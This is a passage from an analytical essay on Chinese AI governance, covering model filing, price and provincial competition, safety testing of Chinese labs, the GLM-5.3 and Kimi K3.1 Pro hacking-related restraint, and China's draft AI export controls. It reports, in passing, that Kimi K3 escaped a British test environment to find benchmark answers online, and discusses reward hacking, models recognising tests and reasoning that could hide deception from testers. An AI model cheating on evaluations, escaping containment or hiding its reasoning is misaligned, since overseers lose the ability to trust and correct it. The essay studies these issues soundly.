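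Her dates do show how fast companies react to each other. New models in the register surged about six months after DeepSeek released R1, and new services built on existing models surged after about three. According to Qian, reviewing a model usually takes two to five months, so many developers must have applied within one to four months of R1's release. That is very little time to train a large model from scratch, so many of them were probably adapting an open model or rushing out one they had nearly finished.

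### Price wars and the race between provinces

Companies compete on price as well as speed. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model for about 1 yuan per million input tokens, a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4. Within weeks Alibaba had cut one model's price by 97 percent, ByteDance had undercut most of the market, and Baidu had made two models free. Large groups can afford this because they earn money from shopping, advertising or games. A startup that sells only models has less money left to train its next one.

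Beijing is campaigning against this kind of competition, which Chinese officials call "involution" (*neijuan*), meaning that everyone works harder and cuts prices until nobody makes a profit. The campaign's main targets have been cars, solar panels and food delivery. Since October 2025, an amended competition law has barred online platforms from forcing sellers to price below cost. Regulators do not seem to have ordered any AI lab to raise its prices.

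Higher prices might well speed up frontier AI development. Startups would have more money for training, and with fewer users to serve, they could use more of their chips for it. The campaign would slow development only if officials also discouraged companies from releasing models to match their rivals', which officials haven't done.

Xi Jinping has also complained about the provinces, asking in July 2025 whether every one of them really had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. A city that pays for an extra model gets the credit, but the whole country bears the cost if a hundred cities pay for nearly identical ones. Local officials still compete for growth and well-known companies, and Xuhui more than doubled its filing reward in two years.

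Party control therefore does little to reduce commercial racing, and it adds a second race between local governments. Frontier labs want better models than their rivals, while cities mostly want companies, filings and products they can count. Only a reward like Hangzhou's 50 million yuan for foundation models comes close to paying for capability, and even that has a low minimum requirement, which Qian gives as 10 billion training tokens. Meituan used 3,500 times as many for LongCat.

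Competition between provinces is more likely to reduce care at launch. A company applies first to the provincial CAC office, and cities in that province may subsidize companies that win approval and count the approvals as achievements. The office also answers to Beijing and has good reason to be strict about political content. But a local official who doubted a model's safety for some other reason would be delaying an approval that the city wants to report. None of the subsidies in the table rewards a developer for finding a fault or delaying a release.

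### Does scarce compute crowd out safety testing?

Chinese labs may do less safety testing because they can't spare the computing power. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that meeting customers' demands took up most of the team's computing resources (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). A lab in that position has little left for research of any kind, including safety research, which brings in no money.

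However, the numbers don't support this explanation very well for testing. Suppose a lab runs its model as an agent on 10,000 tasks, 100 times each, using a million tokens per attempt. This very thorough test would use a trillion tokens. By Cunningham's estimates, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips can process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with its smaller model, so the test would take about two hours, or five to eight hours with the larger model. Testing is also inference, the work that Huawei's chips do best, so it need not take Nvidia chips away from training.

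Some safety work needs much more computing power. To find abilities that a model hides, researchers may have to retrain it several times, and research on new training methods needs experiments on large models. Scarcity could seriously limit both, but extra chips would not necessarily go to this work. The H200s that Beijing approved in July were for training, and labs lose customers if they fall behind, whereas skipping a safety experiment usually does them no visible harm. If scarcity were the main obstacle, labs with plenty of chips would test much more than labs with few. Comparing ByteDance or Alibaba with DeepSeek would be a reasonable check, as would comparing the same lab before and after a large delivery of H200s.

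Slow training could even help, because a developer has more time to notice problems during a 49-day run than during a five-day one, and can test intermediate versions of the model while the rest of the cluster continues training.

The chip shortage matters most once a test has found a serious fault. A lab that can repeat its pre-training in five days might throw the model away and start again, but a lab that needs 49 days on its whole cluster has a strong reason to add a filter, fine-tune the model until the fault stops showing up in tests, and release it.

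## How Chinese developers test and hold back risky models

If party-state control gave developers more time to correct their models, the developers would test for dangerous abilities before a release and sometimes delay or change a model because of the results. Z.ai and Moonshot both did this between August and October 2026. Before then, outside assessments had found that Chinese firms did very little of this testing, or at least disclosed very little.

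### Three companies without a safety framework

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of Chinese and American practice. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, four of which appear below. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points).

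| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
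| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had not published one by June 2026. Since the previous edition of the index, Z.ai's overall grade fell from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F. All three companies failed on risk assessment, which covers how a company tests its current flagship model for dangerous abilities.

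They did better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta and xAI. This is the area closest to what the CAC checks before a launch, so Chinese firms may just be doing the safety work their regulator asks for. But Meta and xAI lost marks there for scandals over children's safety, which makes the Chinese grades look a little better.

The index relies mostly on public information, so a lab that tests thoroughly but doesn't disclose it gets the same grade as a lab that doesn't test. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also notes that Chinese firms may make fewer public promises because they deal with regulators instead. This is a good explanation for missing documents about content, but it is less convincing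 for catastrophic risks, because the filing tests don't cover them and a company would have no obvious official to report its results to.

The reviewers criticized the Chinese firms most harshly for leaving the most serious risks to the government. The institute calls this strategy for highly advanced AI "complete passivity." That seems fair, since the official frameworks describe loss of control at length but give developers no duties, so a company could wait a long time for instructions on it.

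The index does not cover Moonshot, ByteDance or MiniMax, and the evidence ends before the two cases of restraint in the summer and autumn.

### What testers found in the models

Testing models can reveal good safety work that a company never wrote about. In 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

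A model's risk depends on what it can do and how well its safeguards work, so a rise in risk can mean more capable models, worse safeguards, or both. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Wagner and Lindblad in *AI Safety in China*. Some of the increase may come from the new version's methods.

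The platform's results for the first quarter of 2026 showed progress on misuse but not on loss of control. This would be expected if developers worked mainly on faults that regulators and customers notice. The filing tests, for example, cover refusals but not resistance to shutdown. However, the platform also covers American developers, who never go through filing, so the difference can't be attributed to Chinese rules. The evidence for the rules' influence would be stronger if Chinese models improved faster than American ones on refusals but no faster on loss of control.

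The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, has run its own safety benchmark since April 2024. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the best rating. AI Safety in China reports that the models resisted only about half the time when testers asked them to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

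These findings are useful, and they show that a state-backed body was willing to criticise Chinese products. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so customers can't avoid the two high-risk models and the developers face little public pressure to fix them. Participation in the 2026 round was also voluntary, so a company that expected to do badly could stay away. CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results.

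CAICT acknowledges that Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk. If regulators began to penalise such reasoning, developers would have to train the model to keep sensitive content out of it. The model might then write acceptable reasoning that no longer reflected how it reached its answer, and testers would lose one of their better ways of catching a model that deceives them.

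Foreign governments have tested Chinese models too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and US CAISI tested the model before that date and published their results on 23 July. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. It completed an entire simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

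A staged launch like this lets outsiders look for faults before copies of the weights spread. But Moonshot had only four days to act on the results, which is too little time for serious retraining.

The joint evaluation doesn't show whether American safeguards work better, because the testers turned those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. CAISI compared safeguards more directly when it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models, but it seemed harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open-weight models.

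### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 with a warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available to subscribers and through Z.ai's programming interface before the weights came out.

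Z.ai had partly created the problem by deliberately training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. The model also became much better at building attacks, which Z.ai had not intended to the same degree. On ExploitBench, which tests this skill, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 78 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

Z.ai achieved all this by fine-tuning an existing model, GLM-5.2. A regulator watching only for very large training runs might have missed it, and so might the filing process, which apparently doesn't re-examine updates.

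The two-week delay probably helped, because security partners could look for flaws and report them before attackers had their own copies of the model. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. But many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a fix. Z.ai also set the length of the delay in advance, apparently without saying what test result would have made it wait longer. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, with no end date for the restriction.

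There is no public sign that the Chinese government asked for the delay. Z.ai gave its own reasons, and neither account mentions officials. If the CAC had been behind it, it would probably also have restricted the service that Chinese customers were already using, since it normally controls such services. A private request is still possible.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed material related to hacking from the training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practised tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model kept its general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81 percent, while a similar version without the cuts scored 90.5 percent.

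The previous model, K3, scored 33.3 percent on the same test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The share of the improvement that filtering prevented was therefore:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17%

The version that Moonshot released, weakened as a precaution, was still more than twice as good at this test as its predecessor. But the cuts doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which could matter in a long attack where every step has to succeed.

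Filtering probably can't remove much more hacking skill from a model that is still good at programming, because some of that skill comes with general ability, as it did with Mythos. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it may retain what K3 learned before the filtering.

The cuts don't seem to have hurt Moonshot's model much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. This is encouraging because it suggests other labs could filter their data without falling behind. But the case doesn't show how Moonshot would behave if safety measures made its models much less capable.

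Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative to what other labs have released. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, just above the filtered Kimi but below the unfiltered one. If another lab released an open model that scored 95 percent, Moonshot could release one that scored 94 without breaking its rule. A standard based on what an attacker could do with the model would not loosen as rival models improved.

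The filtering also addressed only one kind of danger. In August, attention turned to K3's escape from a British test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Removing hacking material may make such an escape harder, but it doesn't reduce the model's tendency to cheat. The planned release date for K3's weights had passed by then, so the problem came to light too late for Moonshot to withhold that version.

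The state's role is harder to rule out here than with GLM-5.3. About a week before the launch, Beijing proposed banning exports of AI for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot had to choose its training data long before that, so the published draft can't have caused the filtering. Chinese agencies often consult firms while writing rules, so officials may have warned the company earlier, but there is no report that they did.

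Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible to Washington. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and the joint British and American evaluation had just drawn attention to K3's weak safeguards. Foreign pressure therefore explains the filtering at least as well as Chinese pressure does.

### ByteDance's safety department

ByteDance's reorganisation is much weaker evidence. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reported on 12 August that the company had created a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Douyin and Seed, its main AI research team. Its head is Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

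The department grew out of a data team, and most of the work TechNode lists is about data. It finds and cleans training material, generates synthetic data and checks quality. This could support safety, because a developer has to know what is in its data before it can remove anything dangerous. But the same work makes models more capable, and Wang's background suggests that the safety part may be largely about content. More importantly, TechNode doesn't report that the department can delay a model Seed wants to release. It also doesn't report any request from the government to set the department up.

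### Safety as compliance

A common view is that Chinese labs treat safety as an obligation to the regulator and do no more than it requires. Two of China's largest technology companies complied strictly with new rules on humanlike AI in July 2026. Alibaba took the agent features of its Qwen app offline until it could work out how to meet the rules, and ByteDance announced the same for Doubao about a week later, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). No Chinese lab is known to have given up anything comparable over the risk of losing control of an AI system, for which there is no such rule.

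Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that China cares about the same AI safety risks as Americans do. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objects that a substantial part of the CAC's required tests concerns safety as the party defines it. Both claims can be true, because Chinese scientists can write about other dangers while companies' safety staff still have to pass the CAC's tests.

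Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside the leading American labs. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no framework from Zhipu.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. The commitments include testing their models for safety and being more open about what the models can do. The alliance works closely with CAICT, so these promises fall between voluntary practice and compliance. The institute gave companies some credit for signing such commitments, though one reviewer dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference".

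The state seems to leave much to the companies' judgement. ChinAI cites an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, discusses how China regulates frontier AI. The rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

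Some of the companies' voluntary work addresses risks other than hacking. While training GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn its training reward without properly doing the task. Wagner and Lindblad describe similar work at DeepSeek. This work is relevant to loss of control because reward hacking is a small, early form of a model pursuing something its developer didn't want. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to prevent it, because customers won't pay for a coding agent that fakes its results.

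On balance, the compliance view describes most of what Chinese labs do before a release, but it doesn't explain the GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro cases, where no known rule required either company to act. Both cases involved hacking, though, which had already alarmed governments and customers after Mythos. There is no public case in which a Chinese lab held back a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, or because it had deceived its testers. If party-state control were behind the labs' restraint, one would expect more restraint over loss of control than over hacking, because officials have written far more about loss of control than about keeping hacking material out of training data.

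American labs publish much more. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. It lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also describes a review that takes place before the company's own staff start using a new model. Outsiders can check and criticise this reasoning, which they can't do with a confidential file at the CAC.

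However, publishing an argument is easier than delaying a product. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, and that some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. Almost no company let genuinely independent reviewers check its safety tests. OpenAI's staff were using the model widely before external testing was finished, so the testing could have come too late to prevent damage inside the company.

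A pledge that depends on what competitors do has much the same weakness as Moonshot's standard. An American lab can keep going because its rivals haven't stopped, and Moonshot can then release a model almost as capable because the American one already exists.

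## Open weights and export controls

Z.ai and Moonshot took some care over their newest models, but both still published the weights, which nobody can take back. If Beijing wanted more time to correct problems than companies choose to allow, delaying or stopping such releases would be a sensible first step. Officials discussed such limits over the summer of 2026, but the rules they proposed in October would still let most open releases go ahead.

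### Why Chinese firms publish their weights

Zhipu, now Z.ai, kept its best model closed in 2024 but decided to switch to open models after R1 made DeepSeek famous. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Zhipu's product director, Li Zixuan, said that an open model attracts attention and that some of this leads to paid use of the company's API (the connection that lets customers' software use a model on the company's servers). Li also cited trust, saying that American customers "just don't accept" a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu had to offer open models to enter that market at all.

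Scarce chips also encourage labs to release their weights. Graham Webster of Stanford University, who edits DigiChina, points out that a lab with few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains the next model. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies elsewhere can serve those users on their own hardware. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that the publicity from an open release helps startups attract investors and staff, and that Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue from outside companies that serve their models.

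Firms with plenty of servers have less reason to publish their models' weights. ByteDance keeps Doubao closed. Alibaba, which sells cloud services, offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then published the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. A Chinese company's decision to keep a model closed is poor evidence of state restrictions, because the company may just expect to earn more that way.

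### Why the state has allowed it

Open models have given China influence abroad at little cost to the government. According to Cheung and Wang, downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries joined the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

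Webster thinks the pressure on American prices may also appeal to Beijing. OpenAI and Anthropic charge high prices for closed models, and a free model that is nearly as good makes those prices harder to justify. Undercutting them would be an easy way for Beijing to retaliate against American chip controls.

Other explanations are less convincing. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights suit Beijing's idea of security, because ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline and train it on secret data. They add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model once its weights are public. Both benefits are real, but unlike the benefits abroad, neither requires publishing the weights, since Moonshot could give the army or Huawei a private copy.

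A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because few people can afford to run the largest models at a dangerous scale and the United States, which can, already has better models. This seems to understate the risk, since a criminal group can rent chips by the hour and needs far fewer to attack one hospital than a company needs to serve a million customers.

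### From the May roundtable to the October draft

In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Gu Lingyun, an academic in Beijing, said that nobody can recall published weights or see where modified copies go. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Companies would only have to file basic models with a regulator, while frontier models would need a security assessment and would fall under export controls. Models that directly affect national security would in principle stay closed or be released only to a limited group.

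MOFCOM held its own talks soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from early July based on three unnamed sources, describes meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month. Officials discussed limits on the most advanced models, open and closed, including some not yet released. They also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to steal or leak AI technology, and restricting who could fund AI startups. The Financial Times reported on 21 July that the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

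Between those two reports, on 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries should encourage open source. Some foreign observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have paired development with security in this way for years, and Webster thinks the speech left the balance between them undecided. Releases continued after the speech, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July.

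On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. According to MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), 23 of them concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment.

A temporary registration rule took effect the same day and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register with MOFCOM before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The rule also covers exports already under way. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is listed.

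Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly completed the process. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that both had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, could not verify this, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models. The news therefore mattered mainly for future releases and licences.

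The post's wording is odd, because registering is supposed to mean only giving MOFCOM some information. If companies "obtain rights" by registering, officials can presumably withhold those rights. The CAC's filing requirement turned into a licence in much the same way. So far, however, registration seems quick. DeepSeek and MiniMax needed six days at most, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the rule took effect.

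The ministries do not seem to have published a final AI list by early December, which would leave the registration rule in force. Export controls on robots are moving faster. TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that from 29 December companies will need licences to export certain legged robots and their parts, software and technology.

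### What the draft would ban or restrict

China's technology catalogue has two lists. Companies may not export anything on the prohibited list, and they need a licence for anything on the restricted list. The main AI entries are:

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on "core data" | Trained on "important data", or above a threshold for size or ability |
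| Agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set performance levels |
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | – | AI chip design, and fast links for large computing clusters |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and "important data" is the one below it. A model trained on neither still needs a licence if its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it is among the ten most capable models in the world.

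In the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) applied these conditions to real models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is also below the limit on parameters and took roughly a tenth of the calculations, so Meituan could export it freely as long as it stayed outside the top ten.

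These thresholds identify advanced technology, but they are a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking skill, for example, came from fine-tuning, which need not add any parameters. A model's place in the top ten also depends on what other companies release. A model that drops from ninth to eleventh is just as useful to an attacker as before, though controlling it achieves less if better models are freely available.

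The threshold for agents is surprisingly low. One way to reach it is to break a job into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in the planning and a 90 percent success rate on each step. An agent that just met this standard, and could not recover from its mistakes, would finish a 20-step job about one time in eight:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Many ordinary office agents could therefore need a licence. The draft also restricts agents that can choose reliably among 200 or more outside tools, and systems in which at least 60 agents work together.

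### One model, three ways to reach foreign customers

According to its published answers to reporters, MOFCOM counts foreign use of a restricted model as an export only if restricted technology moves from China to another country. The weights stay on the company's servers when a foreign customer sends text and gets answers through an API, a website or an app, but they leave China when the customer runs the model on its own servers abroad. The ministry makes an exception for "lightweight" versions that run on phones and other devices, although their weights also leave the country.

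ERNIE 5.0 is a useful example because it exceeds the parameter limit and Baidu has kept it closed. Suppose Baidu wanted to offer it abroad in three ways and found a serious fault a month later.

| Route | Treatment under the draft | What Baidu could do about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| API: a shop in Malaysia sends questions to Baidu | No export licence | Repair the model or switch it off |
| Licence: a bank in Brazil runs the model on its own servers | Export licence | Ask the bank to install a repair |
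| Download: anyone can copy the weights | Automatic licence before release | Publish a new version, while old copies stay in use |

Companies get an automatic licence almost as soon as they report the export. Baidu could also get one if it put the model on its own cloud servers in Brazil and let the bank use it there. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) notes that models that are already open fall outside the rules, so officials would no longer control ERNIE's weights once Baidu had published them.

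The private licence therefore gets the strictest treatment, even though Baidu knows who has the model and can put conditions in the contract. The public download gets through almost automatically, and nobody can reverse it. If the aim were to allow time for correction, one would expect the public download to be treated more strictly.

The rules could lead to more open releases. If MOFCOM were slow to approve the licence for the Brazilian bank, Baidu could publish the weights for the bank to download. Baidu would lose the licence fee, but it could still sell the bank support or ask for a share of revenue, as Moonshot and Alibaba do with companies that serve their models.

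An automatic licence gives officials some warning before a release, and they could withdraw the privilege if they were alarmed. Much also depends on how broadly MOFCOM interprets the ban on AI that generates malicious code. It might apply the ban only to specialised hacking tools. But a good general model can write malware too, and if the ministry counted such models, it could use the ban to stop a release like Kimi K3's. The ministry hasn't explained which models the ban would cover.

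### Safety brake or protection of national technology?

MOFCOM presents the controls partly as a safety measure. It says it wants to keep AI under human control and prevent technology from spreading improperly. It warns that AI-driven malware could harm national security and humanity if terrorists or other hostile groups obtained it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, also connects the draft to the alarm over Mythos.

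The entries on malware and vulnerabilities fit this explanation well, but the rest of the draft fits it less well. Companies that register have to name the two parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price, but the announcement does not mention test results or a safety plan. MOFCOM's explanation of the AI entries also leaves out biological weapons, even though the same draft would ban exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens.

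The ministry also promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense if the aim is to protect a technological lead. A safety regulator would care more about whether people could still misuse the technology and whether anyone had found a defence.

Chinese commentators mostly describe the draft as protecting national technology. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the economist Cui Fan says the catalogue will help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. 荣 describes a new stage in which technological sovereignty comes first, and sees the sale of Manus to Meta as a major reason for it. Their reading fits the registration rule, which covers the kind of foreign takeover that officials had to undo in the Manus case, and the July talks about theft and foreign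 funding.

Beijing can let companies release their best models to everyone, including American labs, to gain influence abroad, and still try to keep technology at home by stopping foreigners from buying those companies. Published weights reveal only part of what a company knows. They don't come with the training data, the failed experiments or the engineers, all of which an American company would get if it bought Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. If it only downloads Kimi, it can use and study the model but still can't easily train the next one.

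Trade bargaining may also have played a part. The draft came three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), which reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the draft showed how fragile the truce was. MOFCOM says the revision is routine and targets no country. In the same article, Leonhard Xu, a consultant in Berlin, stresses that export control usually doesn't mean an export ban.

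The draft looks like a measure to protect national technology, with a few real safety rules in it. MOFCOM's refusals would be the best test of this. If it blocked an open release because the model was too good at hacking, or made companies submit test results, the safety explanation would become much stronger. If it mostly blocked private deals with American buyers and let every download through, that would support the view that the draft is meant to protect national technology.

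Whichever motive is behind the controls, they would do little to slow the development of more capable models, because they do not apply to training, internal use or launches inside China. Compliance Week describes the general pattern as faster progress inside a controlled area, followed by limits on how models reach everyone else. A lab might lose some foreign licence fees, but it could keep training.

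The draft also seems milder than what officials discussed in June and July, when they considered limits on both unreleased and open models. MOFCOM says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft. The companies may have won the automatic licences in those talks, much as companies helped to soften the generative-AI rules in 2023, though nobody has published an account of what they asked for.

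### Which risks would make Beijing act

Webster notes that Beijing could have stopped the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not, and concludes that officials did not consider the releases an unacceptable risk. He expects them to step in only when a danger they can't reduce in other ways outweighs the economic benefits and prestige of open models.

He thinks political dissent is an unlikely trigger, although outsiders often suggest it. A dissident with an uncensored model would still have to reach people on Chinese platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write. Running the best models at full capacity can also require hardware worth millions of dollars.

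Hacking is a more likely reason for Beijing to restrict open models. An attack using a Chinese open model might hit Chinese systems, and a disaster elsewhere could damage China's reputation as the Covid pandemic did. The researcher Mark Witzke says in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) that China may make the same calculation as the United States once its open models get close to Mythos. Webster is less sure that capability alone would be enough to prompt restrictions. Beijing already assumes that foreign governments can break into its networks, so a new open model adds a threat only if some group has the skills, computing power and motive to attack China but still needs a better model. He doesn't claim to know whether such a group exists.

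A demonstration that a model could help someone design a new pathogen might also turn officials in Beijing against open releases. But they could continue to allow them and require companies to remove dangerous material from the training data or train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Training a model to refuse would be a weak safeguard, because anyone can download an open model and retrain it. Removing the material before training should last longer, although it would also remove knowledge that honest biologists need.

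Officials may also feel they can wait because they expect American labs to run into new dangers first. Webster thinks that even after a serious incident, officials might stop only the most advanced open releases.

His account has held up fairly well since he published it in August. The October draft singles out malware and vulnerability discovery, which suggests that officials worry more about hacking than about dissidents using open models. The draft also stops well short of ending open releases.

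The weakest step is the inference from Beijing's inaction. Officials can only judge a risk they know about, but the filing tests do not measure hacking skill, and the foreign assessment of Kimi K3 came out only days before the weights. Beijing may have judged K3 safe enough to publish, or nobody in the Chinese government may have tested it for hacking skill.

### The case for tiered rules

Tiers are attractive because a single rule for all open models would be either too strict or too weak. Most open models are small or specialised, and reviewing each one would waste scarce expert time. With tiers, testers could concentrate on a handful of frontier models while universities and startups kept publishing as before. China would keep most of the influence abroad that it gets from open weights. Several of China's best-known AI law scholars support some version of tiers, including Zhang Linghan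 and Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' proposed AI law.

Huang Li, another scholar cited by Cheung and Wang, would add a list of models that companies may never publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. This rule at least addresses danger, but as worded it would probably ban almost every good programming model, because finding flaws is part of programming. The regulator would need to set a capability threshold, such as taking full control of a realistic target without human help, and test models against it.

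The October draft has three tiers similar to Chen Bing's. Some technologies are free to export, some need a licence and some may not leave the country. But the draft leaves out the security assessment Chen wanted for frontier models. Instead, companies that publish such a model get a licence automatically.

Even a proper assessment would have to allow for outsiders retraining the model after its weights are published. Testers can estimate this risk by retraining the model themselves beforehand, with a limited budget and a few weeks of work. Moonshot's last two models would have left them little time, since the company published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after launch and those of K3.1 Pro after twelve. A minimum gap of two or three months between the API launch and the release of the weights would give testers a realistic chance to find serious faults while the company could still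 fix them. But Moonshot would lose some of the attention that open releases bring, especially if DeepSeek published a better model in the meantime.

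## Whether Beijing can stop a model more easily than Washington

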